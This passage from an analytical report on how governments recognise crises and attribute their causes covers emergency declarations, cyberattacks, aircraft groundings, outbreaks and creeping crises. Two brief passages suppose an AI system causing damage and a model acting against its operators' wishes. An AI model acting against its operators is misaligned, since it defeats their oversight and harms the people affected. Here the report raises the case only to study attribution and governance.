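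But the definition requires only a *risk* of international spread, and the evidence for one was already strong on 23 January, because the virus was contagious and had crossed borders. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the committee's first meeting. If the panel is right, the sceptical members were applying a higher threshold than the Regulations set. In their defence, they had only a few weeks of incomplete data and had to choose between a full international emergency and nothing. The committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

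A new level above the existing international health emergency, called a "pandemic emergency", came into force on 19 September 2025. It is an international health emergency that is caused by a communicable disease and needs a faster and better coordinated response across governments and societies. It must also meet, or be at high risk of meeting, three conditions: wide spread to and within several countries, health systems there that cannot cope, and substantial social or economic disruption. Officials can therefore declare one before hospitals fill up. The new level would not have helped the committee in January 2020, which was divided over whether to declare an international health emergency at all.

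### Predicting when governments declare emergencies

Bjørnskov and Voigt studied what leads national governments to declare emergencies. They score each constitution from 0 to 1 on six features. Three describe how easy it is to declare an emergency, based on who may declare one, who must approve it and how many grounds the constitution allows. The other three describe what the government gains, namely the power to dissolve parliament, to suspend rights, and to seize property or censor the media.

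The facts of a crisis don't settle the matter alone, because these scores make a difference even after allowing for how bad the crisis was. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found that governments declare more emergencies when their constitutions make it easier, and that countries with no emergency provisions in the constitution, which usually rely on ordinary statutes instead, declare the most. They also found that conditions unrelated to the danger mattered, since governments were more likely to declare an emergency over political turmoil if the country was in an economic crisis.

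Their work on terrorism gives similar results. Their 79-country study, which linked declarations to the number of terrorist attacks, covered only countries with Western-style constitutions. A later study, *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (2022), covered mostly autocratic states and found that their governments also invoked emergency powers more often when declaring an emergency had few political drawbacks. The number of attacks is a crude measure of what officials knew, since one foiled plot might alarm a cabinet more than several small bombings.

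Bjørnskov and Voigt followed 158 countries day by day during COVID-19 and estimated the odds that a government which had not yet declared an emergency would do so. They do not compare the effects of infections and of the powers gained, but their coefficients allow it. If they used natural logarithms, as economists normally do, doubling recorded infections roughly doubled the odds of a declaration on a given day. Raising the score for powers gained by 0.1 had about the same effect. Evidence of the disease therefore mattered a good deal. The ease of declaring an emergency, which had mattered in the earlier studies, did not predict declarations in the main model. Neither did the number of hospital beds, although many governments said they were acting to protect their hospitals.

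Governments can also use other powers instead of declaring an emergency, as India's did. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees during the pandemic without declaring an emergency. Among democracies whose leaders had little power to rule by decree, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that 79 per cent had declared one. Among those whose leaders had extensive decree powers, the share was 60 per cent if a declaration would have brought many extra powers and 41 per cent if it would have brought few. The pattern was less consistent among autocracies. The lack of a declaration is therefore weak evidence that a government has failed to recognise a danger.

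### Emergency powers and deaths in natural disasters

A government that declares an emergency may be responding to the danger or using it as an excuse. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, looked for signs of such misuse in natural disasters, because governments cannot cause an earthquake to gain power. They used up to 1,511 annual observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, and counted only disasters that affected at least one citizen in a thousand. They estimated how the number of deaths varied with a country's constitution, after allowing for the number of people affected, national income, population, type of government and several other factors.

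The study found that more people died where the constitution gave the government more powers in an emergency. The coefficient of 0.807 implies that a typical difference between constitutions (one standard deviation on the scale) went with about 16 per cent more deaths. The power to suspend rights had the strongest association with deaths. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference overall.

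Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. If governments were misusing emergency powers, we would expect the extra deaths mainly where they had declared an emergency, but the association was much the same whether or not they had. The estimates for declarations were imprecise, so a difference could have gone undetected. Another possible explanation is that countries with poorly run governments tend to write constitutions with sweeping powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt checked that disaster-prone countries did not have systematically different constitutions, but this does not rule out a difference in how competent the governments were.

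According to the abstract, human rights also suffer more when an emergency is easier to declare. But the study's main estimates show no statistically significant effect of this kind on either of its two human rights indices. The evidence is better for civil conflict, which increased more after large disasters in countries where an emergency was easy to declare.

### Repression and unlawful emergencies

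The terrorism studies provide more direct evidence of misuse. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that repression usually rose substantially after a government declared an emergency over terrorism. Countries under a state of emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks. This might mean that emergency measures fail or provoke more violence, or that governments declare emergencies when they correctly expect more attacks.

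During the pandemic, Bjørnskov and Voigt counted 132 actions against journalists, such as arrests and new restrictions on reporting. They conclude that many governments used COVID-19 as a pretext to curtail media freedom. Yet governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to take such steps than those that had not. In autocracies, the powers available did seem to matter. Among those with strong emergency powers, 52 per cent arrested journalists, compared with 16 per cent of those with weak ones.

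Misuse can also be measured by whether a government broke its own rules. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and judged 115 (about 13 per cent) unlawful. Unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, which fits the idea that officials can more easily abuse a trigger when people can dispute the facts. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies.

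That last pattern reversed during the pandemic. In *Covid and the Constitution* (2026), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and more likely where the rule of law was stronger. This may be partly because such countries have stricter rules to break. But countries with more permissive emergency provisions also had a higher risk of unlawful behaviour during the pandemic, and the study of 853 declarations found more unlawful emergencies where the constitution allowed more grounds for declaring an emergency.

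## Does a government need to know who or what caused a crisis before it acts?

Governments often protect people from a harm before they know who caused it, but they usually don't punish anyone until they can name a culprit. Even a protective measure depends on some idea of what is causing the harm, such as a particular medicine, aircraft or piece of software. If officials are wrong about that, the measure may not protect anyone.

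### Seeing a harm and knowing its cause

People can see a harm that nobody can explain, though experts sometimes have an explanation before anyone has seen the harm. The table gives a real case of each combination.

| | People know who or what is responsible | People do not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm is visible** | *Exxon Valdez*, 1989: the oil had plainly come from a known ship | Tylenol poisonings, 1982: seven people around Chicago died from cyanide in painkiller capsules, and nobody has proved who put it there |
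| **Harm is not visible** | Ozone loss, 1974–85: chemists had identified the likely cause before anyone reported the ozone hole | SolarWinds, spring to December 2020: spies were inside US government networks and nobody in charge knew |

In the Tylenol case, officials did not know who had poisoned the capsules, but they soon knew the capsules were killing people, which was enough to act on. Health officials told the public to stop taking them, and the manufacturer recalled about 31 million bottles. By early November the federal government had required tamper-resistant packaging for over-the-counter medicines.

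The ozone case shows that identifying a cause can lead a government to take limited action before harm is visible. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when the damage was still a prediction. But the chemical industry held off broader controls until after the ozone hole was discovered.

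### Four stories about a cause

People can agree on the facts of a harm and still disagree about what kind of cause it had. The best-known account of these disagreements is the political scientist Deborah Stone's 1989 article *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*. She sorts causal stories by whether someone acted purposefully and whether anyone intended the result. In the solvent leak, each story points to a different remedy.

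| Story | What happened to the tank | Who gets the blame | Obvious remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident: nobody directed events or wanted the result | An earthquake cracked it | Nobody | Clean water and help with the costs |
| Intent: somebody knowingly caused the harm | The owner drained it into the ground to avoid disposal fees | The owner | Prosecution and damages |
| Mechanical cause: a machine, or a person following orders, carried out somebody else's plan | An automatic pump emptied it on a schedule | Whoever set the schedule | Turn off the pump and change who controls it |
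| Inadvertence: somebody acted purposefully but did not foresee the result | A fire-safety rule had put it underground, where nobody could see it leaking | The people who wrote the rule, but less harshly | Change the rule and inspect the tanks |

People who want a government to act therefore have reason to argue that a harm was not an accident, while people who might be blamed have reason to argue that it was. People can also blame different causes for different parts of one event. In 2018 Hawaii's emergency service sent a false warning of an incoming missile. According to *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter in a public administration textbook, human error caused the alert, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. Retraining staff would address the error but not the flaw, which would require a change to the software.

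A causal story does not determine which remedy a government chooses. *Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of newspaper coverage in the United States, found that journalists first treated measles as an accident of nature that vaccines had made avoidable. Later they blamed people who did not understand vaccination and politicians who did not realise what budget cuts would do, and eventually people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone associates stories about intent with conservatives, but policy moved the other way, with the federal government taking on a larger role in vaccination and states giving local authorities more power to require it.

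Stone's mechanical category covers things that humans "designed, programmed, or trained" to produce certain consequences. An AI system that did damage on somebody's orders would fit this category. If the developers had trained the system for something else, the damage would look more like inadvertence, and officials might not be able to tell which of the two had happened.

### Four arguments within a crisis

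Agreeing on a cause is only one of the things that people argue about in a crisis. Alexander-Shaw, Ganderson and Kyriazi (2026), in *What’s in a crisis?*, divide the politics of a crisis into four contests:

- **Recognition:** is this a crisis at all?
- **Definition:** what is it a crisis of?
- **Attribution:** who or what caused it?
- **Remediation:** what should be done, and by whom?

They think recognition has to come first, because an unrecognised crisis remains an ordinary policy problem. Some financial experts were already writing about a "subprime crisis" in 2007, but most political leaders accepted that there was a crisis only after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Even then, people disagreed about whether it was a banking crisis caused by poor national regulation, part of a recurring cycle in financial markets, or a crisis of capitalism itself.

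The other three contests can happen in any order. Governments bailed out banks in 2008 and imposed lockdowns in 2020 with broad support from the main parties, and the arguments over who had failed to prepare came later. A politician may even start with a remedy and then look for a description of the crisis that justifies it.

Alexander-Shaw and colleagues do not test their scheme, but illustrate it with well-known European crises in which something had obviously gone wrong. When a harm is hidden, recognition may depend on attribution, because officials may not know there is a crisis until somebody traces a strange log-in to its source or a few illnesses to a common one. It is then most useful to distinguish knowing *what* is causing the harm from knowing *who* is responsible for it.

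### Sony, NotPetya and SolarWinds

If protective and punitive measures need different evidence, officials should be able to shelter people, isolate a network or disconnect a machine once they can see harm, even if they don't know who or what caused it. They should issue orders against a particular party only after attributing the harm to it. Cyberattacks are a good test because they can do damage long before anyone publicly names the attacker.

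In November 2014, hackers wiped computers at the film studio Sony Pictures and published its private files. The studio was about to release a comedy about assassinating North Korea's leader. In June 2017, NotPetya, destructive software disguised as ransomware, entered Ukrainian companies through updates to an accounting program called M.E.Doc. It then spread around the world, partly through a Windows flaw that the WannaCry attack had used the month before. The SolarWinds attackers also tampered with software updates, for a network management product called Orion, but they used their access to spy rather than destroy.

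| | Sony Pictures | NotPetya | SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Autumn 2014, exact date uncertain | 14 April 2017, first tampered update | 4 September 2019 at SolarWinds; customers could download tampered updates from 26 March 2020 |
| Destructive attack | 24 November 2014 | 27 June 2017 | None |
| Public discovery | 24 November 2014 | 27 June 2017 | 13 December 2020 |
| First official measure | 1 December 2014: the FBI warns US companies about the malware | 27 June 2017: Ukrainian police warn people about M.E.Doc updates | 13 December 2020: US agencies receive an order to disconnect Orion |
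| Public attribution | 19 December 2014: the FBI names North Korea | 1 July 2017: Ukraine names Russia; 15 February 2018: Britain and the US do so | 5 January 2021: US agencies call it "likely Russian"; 15 April 2021: the White House names Russia's foreign intelligence service |
| First US sanctions | 2 January 2015 | 15 March 2018 | 15 April 2021 |

The order of events fits the hypothesis. In all three cases, a protective measure came within a week of public discovery and before any government had publicly named the attacker. American sanctions came after attribution or on the same day. To impose them, the US government needed to identify only the responsible state, not the individual hackers. It sanctioned ten North Korean individuals over the Sony attack without claiming that they had taken part.

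The response to the SolarWinds breach shows that a government can act on harm that isn't visible. The breach didn't interrupt any services. The security company FireEye found intruders in its own network and traced them to an update of SolarWinds' Orion software. On the day FireEye published this finding, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told civilian federal agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions. The law allows such a directive when a security threat is "known or reasonably suspected", so officials don't have to identify an attacker first.

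But CISA did need to know that the attackers got in through Orion. If FireEye had found only an intruder in its network, CISA would not have known what to disconnect. It could have ordered agencies to isolate whole networks, but that would have interrupted a lot of government work on much weaker evidence. Knowing that the attack came through Orion made the protective measure less disruptive, and probably made officials more willing to order it.

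Officials can act against a particular company to prevent harm if they can show that its product is the source of the danger, but they need a stronger case to treat the company as the culprit. On 4 July 2017, Ukrainian police seized the servers of the company that made M.E.Doc, saying that they were stopping a second attack. They had reason to think the servers were spreading malware, but they did not have to show that the company had meant to harm anyone.

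These cases can't show how often a lack of attribution stops governments from acting, because governments eventually attributed all three attacks. All three involved foreign states, which the United States can punish with sanctions but cannot easily order to stop. A government dealing with a company on its own territory has more options that do not require proof of guilt, including inspections and temporary suspensions.

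### Grounding an aircraft and blaming cucumbers

Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two similar crashes, before they knew what had caused the second. One aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. China grounded the model on 11 March, noting that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after take-off. European regulators followed on 12 March.

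The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on 13 March, a day after saying it saw no basis for doing so. It changed its mind when satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested that the Ethiopian jet had moved much like the Indonesian one. Investigators had not yet established why the Ethiopian jet crashed. Their preliminary report, which pointed to the same automatic flight-control system, came out on 4 April.

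The regulators had similar public evidence on 11 March but different thresholds for recognising an emergency. The Chinese authorities acted because both crashes involved the same model of aircraft in the same phase of flight, while the FAA wanted a closer match between the flight paths. China's early grounding proved right, but a regulator that grounded every model after two crashes would sometimes be wrong, at great cost to airlines and passengers.

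During Germany's 2011 *E. coli* outbreak, officials acted on the wrong cause. Patients were developing kidney failure, and interviews suggested they had eaten more raw salad vegetables than healthy people had. On 25 May, federal officials advised people in northern Germany not to eat raw tomatoes, cucumbers or lettuce. The next day, Hamburg's health authorities announced they had found dangerous *E. coli* on cucumbers from Spain.

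By 31 May, further tests had shown that the cucumbers carried a different strain from the one making people ill. Sales of Spanish vegetables had already collapsed, and on 2 June Russia banned fresh vegetables from the whole European Union. On 10 June German officials identified the source as sprouts from a farm in Lower Saxony. The outbreak killed over 50 people, and the EU later gave growers more than 200 million euros in compensation.

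New infections had already peaked before the warning about cucumbers, so the mistake probably did more harm to growers than to patients. In a faster-growing outbreak, the same mistake could have been much worse, because people who gave up cucumbers might have gone on eating sprouts. But waiting for certainty would also have been risky when people were dying. The advice about salad vegetables rested on a statistical pattern and was easy to withdraw. Naming Spain added little protection for German consumers but did much of the economic damage.

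### Knowing, saying and being believed

Investigators may know who caused a harm months before a government is willing to say so, and the public may not believe the government when it does. Investigators trace a cyberattack by matching its code, servers and methods to a known group. Accusing that group publicly is a political decision, because it can reveal how spies gathered the evidence and create pressure to retaliate.

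NotPetya shows how long a government can take to publicly name an attacker it has already identified. The *Washington Post* reported in January 2018 that the CIA had concluded the previous November, with high confidence, that Russian military intelligence was responsible. The White House publicly accused Russia in mid-February, about three months after the CIA reached its conclusion. Ukraine had accused Russia within four days of the attack. It may have had better evidence, and it was already fighting Russian-backed forces, so it had much less to lose diplomatically.

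Leaders of one government can also disagree in public about who caused a crisis. On 18 December 2020 the US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, said Russia was clearly behind the SolarWinds intrusion. The next day President Trump suggested it might be China. Agencies were already disconnecting Orion, the compromised SolarWinds software, so the disagreement did not delay their defences. However, the formal accusation and the sanctions came only after a new president took office.

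The FBI was much quicker to name North Korea over the Sony attack, but several security researchers doubted the attribution, and some suggested that a former employee was involved. On 7 January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, gave more evidence, saying that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide internet addresses that only North Koreans used. The *New York Times* later reported that American intelligence had been inside North Korean networks for years. If so, some of the best evidence would have been very hard to publish. The United States had already imposed the sanctions on 2 January despite the doubts, so it did not need public agreement on who was responsible before it acted.

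Politicians may also accuse someone before the evidence supports it. After bombs on commuter trains killed more than 190 people in Madrid on 11 March 2004, Spain's government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA. The same day, the UN Security Council passed a resolution condemning ETA by name. Police soon had evidence pointing to Islamist extremists, who turned out to be responsible. Many Spaniards concluded that the government had misled them, and it lost the election three days after the attack.

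Public acceptance could be even harder to win when an AI system is involved. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that when a human and an AI system both contributed to a harm, participants tended to attribute the cause and the blame to the human, even when both had made the same decision. When the system consisted of a language model and a separate tool that acted for it, participants saw the tool as more of a cause than the model. If ministers said that a model had acted against its operators' wishes, many people might therefore still look for a person to blame. Ministers or courts with technical evidence may judge differently from the ordinary people in the study.

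### Warning shots and international agreements

Knowing who or what caused a crisis may matter more when many governments have to act together. One historical comparison of four warning shots (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the discovery of the ozone hole, and COVID-19) found that international agreements seemed more likely when the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, a suitable international body already existed, solutions were available, and governments had political reasons to cooperate.

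Chernobyl met all five conditions. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected unusual radiation. The fallout could only have come from a Soviet reactor, and the Soviet government admitted the accident under Swedish pressure. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was a member. Within five months governments had agreed two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping them.

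The origin of COVID-19, by contrast, remained in dispute, with some people blaming animals and others a laboratory. In the comparison, this dispute is one reason why governments cooperated less readily than they had after Chernobyl. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but it took more than three years to negotiate, cannot be directly enforced and does not include the United States.

The comparison uses four well-documented, distinct episodes that are often mentioned in discussions of AI governance and were followed by different amounts of cooperation. It sensibly includes failures as well as successes, but choosing famous cases leaves out forgotten warning shots, and choosing distinct episodes leaves out many slow harms, whose causes are often the hardest to establish. Because there are only four cases and the five conditions tend to occur together, nobody can tell how much attribution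 contributed on its own.

The cases also give reasons to doubt that clear attribution is sufficient or necessary for a treaty. The source of the Three Mile Island accident was clear, but no treaty followed, since the harm did not cross a border. The source of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident was also clear, and the accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, yet it produced only a non-binding action plan. The Pandemic Agreement shows that governments can conclude a treaty while they still disagree about the cause of a crisis.

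When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists were still debating what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, which had alarmed the public. Scientists had not predicted the hole, but they had a strong general theory that CFCs destroyed ozone, and governments accepted enough of it to limit the chemicals. Two weeks after the signing, researchers announced aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine from CFCs.

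## Why do some serious threats go unrecognised until late?

Officials often miss a slow-building threat because it reaches them as a series of small incidents, each handled before the next arrives. Specialists may understand the danger for years while nobody in government is responsible for acting on it. Careful officials can also miss it by waiting for better evidence, because the chance to prevent the harm may pass before that evidence arrives.

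### What makes a crisis "creeping"

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, define a creeping crisis as a threat to values that a society widely shares or to the systems that keep people alive. It must also have four other features:

- It develops over time and space. It has no clear starting date, and it may grow in one country or industry before it does damage in another.
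- Precursor events foreshadow it.
- It gets varying amounts of attention from politicians and the public.
- The authorities deal with it only partly or not well enough. (The published definition has "impartially", apparently a slip for "partially".)

The definition combines how dangerous a threat is with how many people worry about it, and one can rise while the other falls. AIDS was killing Americans from the early 1980s. The Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985, which made the disease more prominent but no more dangerous.

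Creeping crises can end as vaguely as they begin. The threat may shrink for a while, flare up somewhere else, or continue for years after politicians have declared it a crisis. This makes it hard to say when the authorities have done enough. In an endnote, Boin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled how much attention to a slow threat would be "sufficient" to guarantee that a government intervenes.

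### Incubation and decoys

In *Man-made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner argued that disasters have a long hidden history. He read official inquiry reports on accidents and found a common pattern. Small problems had accumulated for years, but people in the organisation overlooked or misunderstood them because the problems did not fit their beliefs about its hazards. Turner called this the incubation period. It ends when something happens that nobody can reconcile with those beliefs.

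One of Turner's cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in October 1966, killing 144 people. Heaps above the village had slid before, and local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. Residents thought the danger came from very wet waste, and felt reassured when the board agreed to stop tipping it there. But the heap also stood on springs, which continued to weaken it. Turner called the wet waste a decoy, meaning that dealing with it distracted people from a more dangerous problem.

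Boin and colleagues combine Turner's idea with the work of Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complicated technologies such as nuclear plants. Complexity can hide a small fault from the people who run a system. If the system's parts depend closely on each other, the fault can spread before anyone has time to stop it. Such a threat does not grow steadily, so officials who forecast it from last year's trend may be badly wrong.

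Precursor events often work like Turner's decoy, drawing attention to a smaller problem instead of revealing the larger one. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2021), in *Understanding the Creeping Crisis*, give the example of a near miss at a busy airport. Investigators quickly identify an inattentive controller and the airport corrects the mistake, but it still has too many planes.

### Antimicrobial resistance

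Antimicrobial resistance is the ability of bacteria and other microbes to survive the drugs that used to kill them. It grows by natural selection, because each use of an antibiotic kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves more room for the resistant ones. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about this in his 1945 Nobel lecture.

For about twenty years, new antibiotics appeared as quickly as bacteria became resistant to the old ones. Companies then turned to more profitable medicines, and researchers found no new classes of antibiotics between 1987 and 2011. Meanwhile, doctors prescribed antibiotics for illnesses the drugs could not cure, and farmers gave them to healthy animals to make them grow faster. None of this looked like an emergency, because most infections remained treatable.

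The harm is also hard to count. A cancer patient who dies of a resistant infection may appear in the records as a cancer death. A review commissioned by the British government put the toll at about 700,000 deaths a year. A later study estimated that resistance directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019 and contributed to 4.95 million. The larger figure includes everyone who died with a resistant infection, even if a non-resistant infection might also have killed them.

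Outbreaks give some warning, but each one can look like a local problem. Between 2016 and 2018, Pakistan recorded 8,188 cases of typhoid in one outbreak, and 5,274 of them were resistant to most of the usual drugs. Travellers took the disease to Britain and the United States, where doctors found a total of six cases. Hospitals in rich countries can easily manage six patients, but treating them does not change the conditions that produced the resistant strain.

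Even an excellent response to an outbreak can leave its wider causes in place. In 2006 a resistant form of the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which had earlier spread through New York, began to spread through Israeli hospitals. Israel had no system for detecting and stopping it, but specialists started to share data, and the health ministry then told hospitals to isolate carriers. New cases fell by more than three-quarters by May 2008. Other countries learned from this success, but isolating patients does not stop doctors and farmers elsewhere from overusing antibiotics.

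*Conceptualizing AMR as a creeping disaster in terms of pace and space* (Staupe-Delgado, Engstrom and Cadiz, 2023) describes how outbreaks bring attention and concern to antimicrobial resistance before the issue fades from public view. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a similar cycle for environmental problems. The public discovers a problem, becomes alarmed and feels confident about solving it. People then realise how much a solution would cost, or how many of them benefit from the present arrangement, and they lose interest, though the problem usually remains.

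According to *The challenges experts face during creeping crises* (2024), which compares antimicrobial resistance with climate change, expert agencies in a creeping crisis have the extra task of getting the issue onto the agenda themselves, because there is no clear focusing event. In an ordinary crisis, they have to manage uncertainty and time pressure, but they do not have to persuade politicians that something has happened.

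They have had some success. The WHO passed its first resolution on resistance in 1998 and adopted a global action plan in 2015, after which more than 120 countries wrote plans of their own. In 2024 governments at the United Nations agreed to aim for 10 per cent fewer deaths by 2030. Governments have therefore recognised the problem on paper, but most have been reluctant to restrict drugs that patients and farmers want. Boin and colleagues think that a society may knowingly live with a creeping crisis, and treat only its outbreaks, if it depends on whatever is causing the threat.

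### WannaCry

WannaCry was malicious software that encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom to unlock them. It spread by itself through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Over several days from 12 May 2017, it infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Different people had known about parts of the danger for some time, although the attack seemed to come from nowhere.

| Date | Event | Who could see the danger |
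|---|---|---|
| Before 2017 | The US National Security Agency (NSA) exploits the flaw for spying and does not tell Microsoft | The NSA |
| August 2016 | A group called the Shadow Brokers says it has stolen the NSA's hacking tools | The NSA and security specialists |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft issues a fix, reportedly after a warning from the NSA | Anyone who follows Microsoft's security notices |
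| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish the tool that exploits the flaw | Anyone, including criminals |
| Late April 2017 | Researchers find tens of thousands of computers infected with another tool from the same leak | Security specialists |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry spreads around the world | Everyone |

For most of this period, the NSA knew more about the flaw than any other organisation and had a good reason to keep quiet. It would have lost a valuable spying tool if Microsoft had fixed Windows earlier. After the fix came out, many computers remained at risk because their owners had not installed it.

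Many of those computers belonged to the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The attack disrupted at least 80 of its 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. In a precursor event in October 2016, different ransomware had forced a trust in northern Lincolnshire to cancel 2,800 appointments. In March and April 2017, NHS Digital, the service's technology body, told trusts to install the Windows fix. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve.

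The Department of Health had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it with local organisations before the WannaCry attack, and the National Audit Office later found that nobody knew at first who should lead the response. According to *The impact of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure defenders*, many NHS staff, including one at a major hospital with no network security team, relied on Twitter for at least the first week, where information could be wrong or out of date. One account they followed belonged to Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who had stopped most of the spread on the first day by registering a web address that the software checked before attacking.

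WannaCry does not quite fit the definition of a creeping crisis, because it began suddenly, only two months after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited. Boin and colleagues (2021) leave open whether it was a creeping crisis or a sign of a larger one. It makes more sense as a precursor event in a creeping crisis of software flaws kept secret and poorly maintained computers. When NotPetya exploited the same flaw in June, the fix had been available for more than three months.

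### Nobody's job

The NHS was unusual in having a body that gave trusts specific warnings. Often no office is responsible for a slow threat. Boin and Lodge (2019), in *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management*, attribute this to how governments divide the work. Risk managers deal with known dangers whose probability they can estimate, such as a flood of a certain height. Crisis managers respond to urgent events. A slow threat, or "creeping crisis", is too poorly defined for the risk managers and not urgent enough for the crisis managers, so both can justify leaving it alone.

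Boin and Lodge would like a new organisation to watch these threats and decide when to pass them to the crisis managers. They point to the joint centres that intelligence agencies have set up to get around bureaucratic boundaries. A new office could help with the division of work, but it would not remove the political reasons for avoiding responsibility. A minister who announces a creeping crisis draws attention to earlier neglect and takes the blame if the response fails, while one who says nothing may have left office before anything goes wrong.

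Some people also benefit from playing down a threat. Earthquakes caused by gas extraction shook the northern Netherlands for decades, and the state earned hundreds of billions of euros from the gas. After the strongest earthquake, in August 2012, the Dutch mining regulator advised the government to cut production as quickly as possible. The government commissioned more research, and in 2013 the gas field produced more than it had for decades. Officials could defend each study as a sensible way to reduce uncertainty, but the delay also protected the state's gas revenue. Production did not end until 2023.

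### Does everything look like a creeping crisis afterwards?

Warnings are easy to find after a disaster. The definition makes this especially easy, because almost any earlier incident might count as a precursor event and the disaster itself seems to prove that the response was insufficient. If the idea can be applied only in hindsight, it doesn't help an official who has to decide today.

Bayesian Investor (2018), a professional investor's blog, reviews a book about ignored warnings. The book praises someone who predicted that the bank Citigroup would nearly collapse in 2008. But the blogger says that thousands of similarly competent people warn about problems at one company or another, and ignores most of them because the correct warnings look too much like the mistaken ones.

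Boin and colleagues reply partly by narrowing the concept to exclude chronic problems such as poverty, traffic congestion and budget shortages. In their view, a creeping crisis is a new problem that has an uncertain course and could disrupt a whole society. They also accept that people looking for such threats lack hindsight and may be searching for something they have never seen before. The 2021 book adds that some creeping crises go away and only a few do real damage. Calling something a creeping crisis therefore means that it needs watching, which can be true even if no disaster follows.

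This is a fair answer, although "new" is an odd word for antimicrobial resistance, which Fleming described in 1945. It also doesn't solve the blogger's problem. Boin and colleagues say that somebody must assess whether each anomaly is dangerous, but they admit that this assessment still needs a clear method. Ekengren (2026), in *Creeping crises in the Baltic Sea Region*, goes further, writing that creeping crises "will lead to explosions if nothing is done". If that were part of the definition, nobody could confidently call something a creeping crisis before it exploded, so the more modest version from 2021 is easier to defend.

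Treating a precursor event as the start of a disaster can be a serious mistake. In February 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of a strain of swine flu that scientists thought might resemble the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn. It stopped in December after some of them developed a rare paralysing illness, and the pandemic never came. The decision to vaccinate early may still have been reasonable, because waiting for a pandemic to begin would have left too little time to vaccinate everyone.

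### When is the evidence good enough to act?

A simple model shows how an official might weigh the cost of a false alarm against the cost of delay. Suppose that acting costs *C*. If the threat is real and nobody acts, the loss will be *L*. Acting in week *n* averts a share *f*(*n*) of that loss, and this share shrinks as time passes. If the official thinks the threat is real with probability *p*, then acting averts an expected loss of *p* × *f*(*n*) × *L*. That is worth more than the cost when

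*p* > *C* / (*f*(*n*) × *L*).

The right-hand side is the threshold that the probability must exceed. It rises over time because late action costs as much as early action but prevents less harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that the action costs a tenth of the possible loss, so *C*/*L* = 0.1, and that the decisive period lasts twelve weeks and shrinks evenly, so *f*(*n*) = 1 − *n*/12. The official initially gives the threat a 1 per cent chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 99.

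A certain kind of suspicious log-in might appear in 60 per cent of weeks when an intruder is in the network and in 40 per cent of weeks when nobody is, which makes it 1.5 times as likely if the threat is real. By Bayes' rule, each week with such a log-in multiplies the odds of an intruder by 1.5, provided that the signals are independent of each other. If the odds start at 1 to 99, six such weeks in a row raise them to about 11.4 to 99, a probability of about 10 per cent.

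| Week | Share of loss that action still averts | Bar, if *C*/*L* = 0.1 | Probability, signals 1.5 times likelier | Probability, signals 3 times likelier | Bar, if *C*/*L* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 83% | 12% | 2.2% | 8% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 75% | 13% | 3.3% | 21% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 88% | 4% |
| 10 | 17% | 60% | 37% | 99.8% | 12% |

With the weaker signals, the official never acts. The probability is 10 per cent in week 6, when the bar is 20 per cent, and 37 per cent in week 10, when the bar is 60 per cent. In week 11 the bar reaches 120 per cent, so even certainty would not justify acting. The example also assumes that a signal arrives every week, which makes action more likely, since a week without one would lower the probability.

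An official can decide not to act week after week without making a mistake in any single week, because on the evidence available, acting would always have cost more than it was likely to save. If the threat is real, however, the full loss follows, and a later inquiry will find an unbroken series of warnings. The underlying problem is that the evidence was too weak and the only available action too expensive, though the inquiry might blame the official's caution.

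Better evidence makes a large difference. If each signal is three times as likely when the threat is real as when it is not, the probability reaches 21 per cent in week 3, above the 13 per cent threshold. The blogger is in effect complaining that this ratio is close to 1 for financial warnings, in which case even a long series of them should barely change anyone's mind.

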